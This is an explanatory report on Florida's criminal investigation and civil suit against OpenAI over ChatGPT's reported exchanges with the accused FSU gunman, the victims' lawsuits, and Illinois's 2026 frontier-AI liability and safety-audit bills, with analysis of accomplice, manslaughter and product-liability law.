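# Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI and state AI liability bills in 2026

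## The shooting, the bills and the legal terms

In 2026 Florida and Illinois each tried to settle what responsibilities an AI company has when its product plays a part in people's deaths. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because a man accused of a mass shooting had consulted its chatbot, ChatGPT, beforehand. The Illinois legislature considered several bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic first backed opposing bills. The bill OpenAI backed would have protected developers from lawsuits over disasters, but the company disavowed that protection in May. A different bill, on safety plans and outside audits, became law in July.

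### The shooting and the case against Phoenix Ikner

Florida State University is a public university of about 44,000 students in Tallahassee, the state capital. Just before noon on April 17, 2025, a gunman parked a Hummer near its student union and tried to shoot a student with a shotgun, which malfunctioned. He switched to a .45-caliber pistol and killed two men who worked on the campus: Robert Morales, the university's dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a regional manager for a food-service contractor. He also fired at students on the lawn, outside the bookstore and in the food court. A campus police officer, Cody Poppell, rode his motorcycle toward the gunfire and shot the gunman in the face. The attack lasted three minutes and three seconds, according to the official timeline in FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons*.

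On May 14, 2025, a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious charges, indicted Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student at the university and the stepson of a sheriff's deputy. The charges are two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, as WTXL reported in *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025). The grand jurors concluded that he had picked his victims at random, taken the guns from his parents' home and acted alone. Eleven months later, state prosecutors were investigating whether a chatbot had helped him.

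News organizations disagree about the number of wounded. NPR reported five injured in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, carried by Michigan Public. The Associated Press reported six wounded in *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (2026), carried by Jacksonville Today. On the day of the shooting, the campus police chief counted five people with gunshot wounds and a sixth who was hurt running away, which explains both figures. Excluding the gunman, two people died and six were injured. The number of wounded can't be inferred from the seven counts of attempted murder, because the charge doesn't require an injury. The counts probably cover the five people with gunshot wounds and two others whom the gunman targeted but did not hit.

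Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to WTOP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025). His trial has been postponed from November 2025 to March 2026, then to October 2026, and now to June 8, 2027. Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) covers the latest delay, which Ikner's lawyers requested, citing the volume of evidence and his mental health. No jury has yet weighed the evidence, which includes more than 200 AI messages.

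### What the two states did in 2026

Illinois senators introduced four relevant bills within three days in February, two months before Florida's first announcement. Two of them dealt with safety planning, and both date from February 3, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois Senate Bill SB3261* (2026) and BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026). SB 3261 would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, according to the summary in LegiList's *SB 3261*. SB 3312, the AI Safety Measures Act, would have required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*.

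The other two bills took opposite approaches to liability. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the liability shield. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described OpenAI's support for it as a marked shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. SB 3590, the AI Product Liability Act, would have set rules for suing developers over defective design or inadequate warnings, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026).

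The bill that became law was SB 315, which has the same title as SB 3312. It passed the senate 52 to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and Jenna Schweikert of Capitol News Illinois reported that it passed the house unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it at a ceremony in Chicago (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

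Florida's actions all came from the office of its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier. He announced an inquiry into OpenAI in a social media post, which the website Townhall reproduced. His staff at first would not tell reporters whether the inquiry was civil or criminal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026). Twelve days later, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced that it was criminal in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). In June, the office also filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), it called the suit the first by any state.

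In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for AI companies. He released no full text, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), and legislators will not consider the proposal before March unless someone calls a special session. Later that month he sought a temporary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while a case is pending. Perry (2026) reported the motion in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, and WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) says he filed it in Highlands County, in the same judicial circuit as the June suit.

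| Date in 2026 | Florida | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| February 3 | | SB 3261 and SB 3312 (safety plans) introduced |
| February 4 | | SB 3444 (liability shield) introduced |
| February 5 | | SB 3590 (product liability) filed |
| April 9 | Attorney general announces an inquiry into OpenAI | |
| April 21 | The inquiry becomes a criminal investigation | |
| Mid-May | | OpenAI disavows the liability shield |
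| May 22 | | Senate passes SB 315; SB 3444 and SB 3312 go back to the Assignments committee |
| May 27 | | House passes SB 315 |
| June 1 | State sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in civil court | |
| July 6 | | Governor signs SB 315 |
| September 8 | Attorney general proposes new crimes for AI companies | |
| September 28 | Attorney general asks for a temporary injunction | |
| Early December | No charges against OpenAI and no ruling on the injunction have become public | SB 315 is not yet in force |

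SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). So nobody has yet had to comply with a new rule or pay a penalty.

### Liability, fault and shields

Most of the legal terms in these disputes are older than computers and can be explained using the example of a van rental company. Suppose the brakes on one of its vans fail on a hill and the van hits a pedestrian.

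The pedestrian can sue the company for her hospital bills and lost wages. This is civil liability, which exists mainly to compensate, and she generally wins if her account is more likely true than not. A prosecutor may also charge the company or its manager with a crime. Criminal liability exists to punish, and the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. One crash can lead to both cases, and their outcomes can differ.

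A state can also sue in civil court, as Florida did in June when it asked for damages and an end to the practices described in its complaint. A company cannot go to prison, so criminal punishment has to take other forms. Uthmeier's September proposal lists heavy fines, payment to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

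Legal standards also differ in how badly the company must have behaved to be liable. Under strict liability, the rental company pays because its brakes failed, even if it had serviced them perfectly. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, such as skipping a brake check that any sensible firm would have made. Recklessness is worse because it involves consciously disregarding a serious risk, as when a manager rents out the van after a mechanic has told him the brakes are failing. Intent is the most serious, and would mean that the manager cut the brake line because he wanted a crash.

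Each step up is harder to prove, because from recklessness onward the case depends on what somebody knew or wanted. Civil suits over accidents usually require only negligence, while serious crimes usually require more. Uthmeier mixed these levels when he told reporters that his investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". What people knew points toward recklessness, but what they should have done is the language of negligence.

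A liability shield, also called a safe harbor, removes liability for some of the lower levels of fault. For example, a state that wants to attract rental companies might bar lawsuits against a company over a crash if it has posted its maintenance plan online and did not cause the crash recklessly or on purpose. The pedestrian hit by the van that had missed its brake check would have won her case before this law, but now she would get nothing from the company. She could still sue if the manager had ignored the mechanic's warning. SB 3444 would have done much the same for AI developers, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

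SB 315 works like a state law that leaves the rules for lawsuits unchanged but requires every rental company to have an outside mechanic inspect its vans each year. A company that refused would be fined, whether or not one of its vans had ever hit anyone.

Florida's case is closer to a version of the story in which the van's brakes work and a customer deliberately drives it into a crowd. The customer is guilty, and whether the company shares his guilt depends on what it did for him and what it knew. A clerk who heard the plan and handed over the keys could also be guilty, because Florida law treats a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the one who carried it out. The publisher of the road atlas in the van would not be guilty. Uthmeier likens OpenAI to the clerk, while OpenAI in effect likens itself to the publisher, maintaining that ChatGPT gave factual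 answers available all over the internet.

### Two deaths and a hundred

SB 3444 covered only what it termed critical harm, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines as harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does $1 billion or more in damage. The Tallahassee shooting had eight victims, dead and injured together. If SB 3444 had been Florida law that April, it would have changed nothing: the victims' families could have sued OpenAI for negligence, as they have since done, and the shield would not have applied. (SB 315 uses another term, catastrophic risk, with a threshold of its own.)

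In a case the size of the shooting, lawyers examine one user's conversations. They ask what the chatbot told him, whether he would have done the same without it, and whether anyone at the company should have noticed. The user himself chose to kill, and courts have long experience dividing blame between killers and those who supplied them. If the families win, a company like OpenAI can pay the damages.

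The same questions arise when a hundred or a hundred thousand people die, along with harder ones. The definition of critical harm sets a minimum amount of damage but no maximum. A large developer could pay a billion dollars, but no developer could pay for an epidemic that somebody engineered with its model's help. When a company owes more than it can pay, victims don't get the money they are owed, and the company has little more to fear than it would from a smaller debt that also bankrupted it. There may also be nobody to prosecute if the system did the damage without anyone asking it to. A verdict years later is a poor remedy for mass death, which is a reason to write rules for what developers must do beforehand. Supporters of a liability shield can start from the same large numbers and worry that a single verdict could destroy a company that had been no worse than careless.

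Because SB 3444 drew the line at a hundred, a careless developer that had published the required documents could have owed damages for an accident that killed ninety-nine people and hurt nobody else, but nothing for one that killed a hundred.

### The four positions

Florida's attorney general says that a company whose chatbot helps someone commit a crime can share the guilt. The families suing OpenAI want developers to pay for the harm their products do, through civil suits of the kind SB 3590 was meant to govern. Supporters of SB 3444 would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it published its safety documents and did not cause the harm recklessly or on purpose. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 to impose safety duties before harm occurs, with third-party audits of the largest developers and penalties for violations even if no one gets hurt.

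## Florida's case for holding OpenAI criminally liable

Attorney General James Uthmeier's theory starts from Phoenix Ikner's exchanges with ChatGPT. The Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site, obtained more than 13,000 messages from them, dating back to March 2024. *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*, by the site's reporter Caputo (2026), describes a young man who used the chatbot as a confidant and coach. He uploaded photos of himself and asked whether he was fat or ugly, and told it several times that he felt worthless. Orlando Weekly adds that he kept bringing up Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The night before the attack, he wrote that God had left him behind and wondered whether suicide was a sin.

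### The morning of April 17

Shortly after 9 a.m., nearly three hours before the first shot, Ikner asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" ChatGPT described a lockdown, heavy national media coverage and condolences from the president. He asked how many victims it usually took to get on the news. ChatGPT said the unofficial threshold was three or more dead, not counting the shooter. He then asked about "3 plus at FSU", and it said such a shooting would almost certainly get national coverage, according to ClickOrlando (2026).

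He also asked about 12-gauge shotguns, Glock pistols and the prisons where Florida keeps school shooters. When he asked when the student union was busiest, ChatGPT said between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. Three minutes before the first shot, he asked his last question, which was which button released the safety on a Remington shotgun. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions, Caputo reported. The gunman fired his first shot at 11:57 a.m., WLRN (2026) reported, during the hours ChatGPT had given.

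Uthmeier told reporters in April that the chatbot had advised Ikner on what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with which gun and whether a gun would be useful at short range, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the exchanges that Caputo and ClickOrlando quote are about how to operate guns, and neither quotes ChatGPT recommending one gun over another. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, noted that it is also unclear whether Ikner followed any such advice. He may not have had much choice of gun, since the grand jury concluded that he took the guns from his parents' home. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026).

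Ikner wrote about a shooting at his university as something that might happen, and he did not state a plan in any of the quoted messages. A prosecutor would have to argue that anyone reading his questions in order would have realized he was planning a shooting.

### The person on the other end of the screen

Uthmeier said in April that his prosecutors told him that if a person had given those answers, "we would be charging them with murder." According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), he reasons that under Florida's rule on principals, a human adviser would face the same murder charge as the gunman.

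If a friend had listened to Ikner's despair and his talk of McVeigh for a year, and then got all of those questions in one morning, the friend would have had no innocent explanation left by the time Ikner asked how to take the safety off. If the friend answered anyway, few jurors would care that the same answer was in the shotgun's manual. OpenAI built and makes money from a product that holds conversations like this one without a person reading along. If the lack of a human reader were a complete defense, a company could avoid criminal liability by automating the jobs in which an employee would have noticed something. This is Florida's best argument, and it doesn't depend on believing that ChatGPT has a mind.

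Uthmeier concedes that ChatGPT isn't a person, but argues that prosecutors have long charged corporations, which aren't people either. He also concedes that he is in "uncharted territory" and, according to Michigan Public, is uncertain whether OpenAI is criminally liable at all.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". She said it gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful. She called it a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. After the shooting, the company gave police information about the account it believed to be Ikner's, and it says it is still cooperating. It has made similar arguments in federal court, where victims are suing it. In one filing, it argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned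 (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later one, it argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

OpenAI's later cooperation with the police matters less than the other points because it can't undo the help the company's product had already given the gunman. It may still make prosecutors less eager to bring charges.

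### What the subpoenas demanded

Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution subpoenaed OpenAI on April 21 for all policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on working with the police, including when to report a possible crime. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the demand covered every version in force from March 1, 2024, when Ikner's logs begin, to April 17, 2026, a year after the shooting. The materials from that last year would let prosecutors see what OpenAI changed after the shooting.

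The office also asked for OpenAI's public statements about the attack, and for charts of the company's leadership and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT as of March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024, and the day of the shooting. The company had until May 1, 2026, to respond, according to Particle, a news aggregator that credits the date to a Tampa television station. Caputo reported a second subpoena for all the information in Ikner's account.

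Investigators can learn the company's rules from its policies and use staff lists to help work out who wrote them. Neither would prove that anyone at OpenAI had foreseen a conversation like Ikner's and let it happen. That kind of proof would be in risk assessments, safety test results or messages among employees, which the published list does not mention. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, made a similar point to the news agency AFP, in a report The Star published as *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). He said a clear-cut case would probably involve internal documents that recognized the risks and a company that didn't take them seriously enough. He said a conviction without such documents was possible in theory but would be difficult.

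Prosecutors may have asked for them since. In September Uthmeier expected to send another round of subpoenas within about a week, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). By then the investigation also covered the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida in April 2026. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and about whether neighbors could hear a gunshot.

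### A crime by someone else, and an act of help

Uthmeier relies on section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. To convict OpenAI under it, prosecutors would have to prove that someone else committed or attempted a crime, that OpenAI did or said something that helped, and that OpenAI intended the crime to happen. Neither Uthmeier's summary nor the text of the section includes intent, but Florida courts require it, and judges instruct juries that an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to be committed.

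To convict OpenAI as an accomplice, Florida would have to prove the murders to OpenAI's jury. This is the easy part of the case, because many people on campus witnessed the shooting. Ikner has not yet been tried, but Florida can try an accomplice without first convicting the gunman.

Whether ChatGPT's answers counted as help is a closer question than OpenAI suggests. Words are enough, since the statute covers anyone who "counsels" a crime. It also doesn't matter much that the information was public. A lookout who tells a burglar that the street is empty is an accomplice, even though any passer-by could see the same thing.

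Some of the answers helped less than they seem to have, though. The instructions for the safety were the most specific and came closest to the attack, but they were for the shotgun, which malfunctioned, and the gunman killed both men with a pistol. Because the statute also covers attempts, the instructions fit a charge of aiding the attempted murder of the first student better than a charge of aiding the murders. And a student at the university could probably have guessed that the union was busiest around lunchtime.

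The exchange about news coverage may be the most damaging one. Someone who seemed to want attention learned from ChatGPT how many people had to die for him to get it. Tokson described ChatGPT to AFP as a product that "encouraged this crime", which OpenAI denies. John Banzhaf, a law professor, told The College Fix that most AI programs are designed to support and validate whatever a user proposes, even suicide or murder. The quoted answers from that morning read more like an encyclopedia than like encouragement. A jury could still find that they assisted. (Whether the First Amendment protects such answers is a separate problem for the state.)

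The help would also have to come from OpenAI itself. In WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compared the company to the maker of a car that somebody uses to commit manslaughter. The comparison is fair regarding the user's guilt, but a chatbot, unlike a car, answers questions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal treated a chatbot's words as its owner's when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about fares that the chatbot on its website had given a customer. That was a civil negligence case, which didn't require proof of the airline's intent.

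Uthmeier also faults OpenAI for inaction, saying in September that Ikner's questions should at the very least have raised a red flag that reached the police, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). An alert sent after the question about the safety would have come too late. One sent after the 9 a.m. question would have given officers almost three hours, if they had judged a hypothetical question worth acting on.

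This is reasonable to want from OpenAI, but a weak basis for a criminal charge. Criminal law seldom punishes a failure to act unless the defendant had a legal duty to act, and OpenAI maintains in the civil cases that it had no duty to warn. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks prosecutors will have a hard time. He also asked how much people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they might be planning crimes.

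### Intent

The accomplice theory will probably fail on intent. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains the intent standard by comparing two federal prosecutions. It covers American law in general rather than Florida's.

Backpage was a classified-ads website where much of the advertising was for prostitution. Its employees rewrote the ads to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. According to its indictment, FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after federal agencies and Congress had warned it several times. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended anyone to distribute the drugs illegally. The guide concludes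 that someone who helps with a crime generally has to want it to succeed to be criminally liable, and that knowing about it and being indifferent is not enough.

They identify three differences between the two companies. Backpage's help was detailed and tailored, it was useful mainly to criminals, and Backpage built its business around them. ChatGPT resembles Backpage only in the first respect. Its answers to Ikner were detailed, but it would have given a duck hunter the same information about the Remington, and nobody has shown that OpenAI designed anything to attract murderers.

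The detail in the chatbot's answers is Florida's best fact about them, but it is weak evidence of anyone's purpose. Detail counted for more against Backpage, because rewriting an ad line by line is evidence that the employee knew what he was doing and wanted it done. A chatbot produces detail for everyone, without anybody at the company paying attention.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing, and held that providing a generic service that bad actors later misuse did not qualify. The decision doesn't bind a Florida court interpreting Florida criminal law, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely cite it.

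### Whose state of mind counts

No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the shooting, so it is unclear whose intention a jury would examine.

Courts judge a corporation's state of mind by that of its employees. Under a federal rule that the US Supreme Court laid down in 1909, in a case about illegal railroad rebates, a company is guilty when an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors in any state would also look first for a guilty employee. Executives who decided how ChatGPT should handle violent questions may have known that some user would misuse the answers, but they didn't know about Ikner, and it's hard to see how they could have wanted him to succeed. Some federal courts add together what several employees knew, but doing that here wouldn't show that anyone at the company had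 that purpose.

Prosecutors could try treating ChatGPT as the employee. Uthmeier's hypothetical about a person suggests this approach, and the Just Security guide suggests that courts may eventually face such arguments as AI systems act more independently. A court would have to find that answering Ikner was within the scope of ChatGPT's job and that it benefited OpenAI. The answers were plainly within that scope, and they benefited OpenAI about as much as any others. But the court would also have to find that the software intended to help commit murder. No American court is known to have done that, and a Florida judge would be making new law in a murder case.

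Prosecutors might have a stronger case on facts like those of a February 2026 shooting in British Columbia. The suspect had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned the account months earlier. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company's systems had flagged the posts and alarmed employees had considered calling the police, but the company decided against it. Identifiable people therefore knew about one dangerous user and chose not to report that person. But they don't seem to have wanted a massacre, so the evidence would support recklessness better than complicity in murder.

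### Manslaughter without intent

Florida's manslaughter statute, section 782.07, covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone intended to kill. Under the state's jury instructions, culpable negligence is far more than ordinary carelessness. The defendant must have shown a gross and flagrant disregard for human life, and must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. This standard is close to recklessness but slightly easier to meet, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant actually knew of the danger.

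Uthmeier may have this in mind. CNN's report, Gold (2026), *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*, quotes him as wanting to learn who "should have known what", while NPR quotes him as saying "should have done what". He then spoke of individuals who knew that such tragedies might happen and "still turned to profit". That describes recklessness and has little to do with aiding and abetting. The lawyers AFP consulted also considered negligence or recklessness the most plausible charges and noted that such charges are often misdemeanors. In Florida, injuring someone through culpable negligence is a misdemeanor, but killing someone that way is a second-degree felony.

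Prosecutors have a poor record with this kind of charge against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The state argued that executives had known about the defect and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and charged the distracted backup driver instead. The Just Security guide contrasts these cases with that of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had previously threatened people or other dogs or got out of control in some 30 incidents, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The guide suggests that a comparable AI developer would be one that received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and still chose not to add feasible,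 widely recognized safeguards.

OpenAI can also argue, as Ford and Knoller could not, that a killer's own decision came between its conduct and the deaths. Prosecutors can sometimes overcome that defense. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted both parents of a teenage school shooter of involuntary manslaughter. Unlike OpenAI, though, those parents had only one person to watch, their son, and had bought him the gun.

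OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and the chance that any given question about a shotgun's safety comes from a murderer is tiny. That makes "likely to cause death" very hard to prove. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they charged more narrowly that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could miss a plan spread over a series of harmless-looking questions, had a workable way to detect such plans, and released the product without that safeguard. They would need documents from before April 17, 2025, to prove this. In its civil suit, Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If the state can prove that, and if the warnings concerned violence like this, a manslaughter charge would become realistic. It would still probably fail, but it has a better chance than the accomplice theory.

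### Punishing a company

If OpenAI were convicted of first-degree murder, the sentence under Florida law would be death or life in prison, neither of which can be imposed on a company. The state's general statute on fines, section 775.083, doesn't provide an alternative, because it excludes capital felonies, which include first-degree murder. For manslaughter, the statute allows a fine of $10,000, or twice the offender's gain or the victim's financial loss if that is more. A court could also order restitution. Uthmeier has left open the possibility of charging employees, who could go to prison if convicted.

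Other companies have paid far more for crimes. Purdue Pharma received more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties in April for its part in the opioid crisis. That case, like the earlier ones against Volkswagen and Pfizer, depended on decisions that people at the company had made. Tokson thinks a conviction could seriously damage OpenAI's reputation even if the sentence were modest.

### The September proposal

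On September 8 Uthmeier asked for a law with new penalties designed for companies. According to CBS News, it would apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime, including any business with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. It could extend to social media companies that use AI. Of the penalties he listed, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of business after a conviction would worry OpenAI much more than a $10,000 fine.

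Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove under the proposal, The Capitolist reported. If they had to prove that the company intended the crime, the law would add new punishments but leave Florida with its hardest problem, proving the company's mental state. If they only had to show that the chatbot took part, a company could be guilty even after taking every reasonable precaution, and perhaps so could a business that only distributed someone else's model. That would be strict liability, which courts rarely accept for crimes as serious as murder. Requiring recklessness would be the sensible middle ground, but it would come close to what culpable negligence already covers.

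Uthmeier doesn't think that asking for a new law concedes that the old one falls short. He said in September that the corporation behind a chatbot "can" be charged, and his criminal investigation continues. Lawmakers also often clarify a rule that prosecutors believe they already have. Still, FOX 13 reported that the proposed law would focus on the actions and words of AI systems. Under such a law, prosecutors wouldn't have to find a guilty employee. The concession is plainer on punishment, where Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company" and then listed penalties that the murder statute doesn't provide.

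Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that prosecutions are no replacement for regulation, which would be "a much more sensible system". Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University told WUFT that the Florida case is important, whatever its outcome, because it draws attention to the dangers of AI systems.

No legislator appears to have filed a bill based on the proposal by early December 2026, and Florida had not announced a charge against OpenAI or anyone who works there. On September 29, the last detailed account, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), still described a probe into possible charges. A new statute could not be used to prosecute anyone over the Tallahassee shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish anyone under a criminal law passed after the act, so Uthmeier has to rely on the laws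 that Florida had in April 2025.

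## The case for making developers pay victims

The people hurt in Tallahassee can sue OpenAI for damages without a new criminal law and without proving that anyone at the company wanted an attack. A civil jury has to decide only whether the company probably failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product, and whether that contributed to a death or an injury.

Supporters of making developers pay victims think courts already have most of the rules they need, because courts have handled dangerous products for more than a century. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), "No law has an AI exemption." Supporters want legislatures to fix the old rules where they fit software badly, and some Illinois legislators have drafted bills to do that.

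### The widow's suit and the survivor's

Vandana Joshi and Tiru Chabba had been married for 18 years and had two children, aged ten and four, when the gunman killed him. On May 10, 2026, Joshi sued eleven OpenAI companies and Phoenix Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee. Her *Complaint* (2026) contains eight counts. Six are against OpenAI alone: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, negligent design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. Another accuses Ikner of battery, and the last accuses all the defendants of wrongful death. "OpenAI knew this would happen," Joshi said in a statement quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

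Reese Gourley, a student from Pennsylvania whom the gunman shot, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August. Gourley wants punitive damages as well as compensation for physical injuries, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and it defines gross negligence as something close to recklessness. So Gourley will need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew, and Joshi will need the same for her gross negligence count. Much of that evidence would be in the internal documents that Florida's prosecutors also need.

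Two other women, Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall, have sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the same court. By September, the company faced more than 50 consumer-harm suits, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Thirty new suits concerned the mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect months before the shooting.

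None of the Tallahassee suits has come to trial. OpenAI has asked the court to throw out a woman's suit over the shooting, Law360 reported. In October Joshi told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on her suit or Gourley's had become public by early December. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss will decide whether OpenAI would have to pay if everything the plaintiff alleges were true.

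### What OpenAI owed to bystanders

Chabba was a bystander, and his claim does not arise from any use he made of ChatGPT. Joshi must first establish that OpenAI owed Chabba a duty of care. People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, and OpenAI relies on that rule. But Florida courts also hold that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care to limit it. Joshi's lawyers argue that a chatbot that will discuss the details of a mass shooting creates such a risk.

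They also argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty by adopting a mission to benefit "all of humanity". This argument is weak because courts usually find a voluntary duty when a defendant has started to provide a specific service, such as guarding a building, and done it carelessly. Mission statements make no specific promise to anyone, and companies would soon stop writing them if judges treated them as binding.

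Negligent entrustment is a more promising legal theory but hard to apply to these facts. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court held that Kmart could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. Kmart's clerk dealt with the buyer in person, whereas Joshi has to argue that OpenAI knew or should have known about Ikner from his messages, although no public evidence suggests that an employee read them. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a much stronger argument on this point because OpenAI's staff had reportedly debated calling the police.

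Whether OpenAI should have known depends partly on how one reads the messages. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company, arguing that most people who think about suicide never shoot anyone, and that a student who asks what would happen after a shooting at his university may be afraid of one. That is right about each question taken alone, but Joshi's lawyers rely on the messages as a whole. In the month before the attack, they say, Ikner discussed with ChatGPT the shootings at Columbine and Virginia Tech and a 2014 shooting at Florida State. He uploaded photos of his stepmother's guns. He asked which ammunition would do the most damage to a body, and ChatGPT told him where on the head a shot was most likely to kill. It advised him to see a therapist but suggested a suicide hotline only twice.

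OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn anyone addresses only part of Joshi's case. She can argue that ChatGPT should have stopped answering, without having to convince a judge that the company should have called the police. Stopping would not have required OpenAI to guess whom to warn or to have a stranger read anyone's messages.

### What makes a chatbot defective

Joshi's product liability claims depend less on what OpenAI knew, but they raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. Product liability law developed for things like cars and ladders. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten a poisonous mushroom and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but the information in it wasn't.

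If a court sees ChatGPT as similar to the mushroom encyclopedia, Joshi loses her strict liability claims. Her lawyers point out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product on its website and sells it in the same form to everyone. They also note that it has an icon and responds to physical swipes, but so does an electronic encyclopedia. A better precedent for them is a May 2025 ruling in a suit over a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. A federal judge in Orlando allowed product claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The decision doesn't bind the court in Tallahassee, but it suggests how Joshi should describe the defect. Her best claim is that ChatGPT's design let it treat a year of messages as unrelated questions, regardless of whether each answer was accurate.

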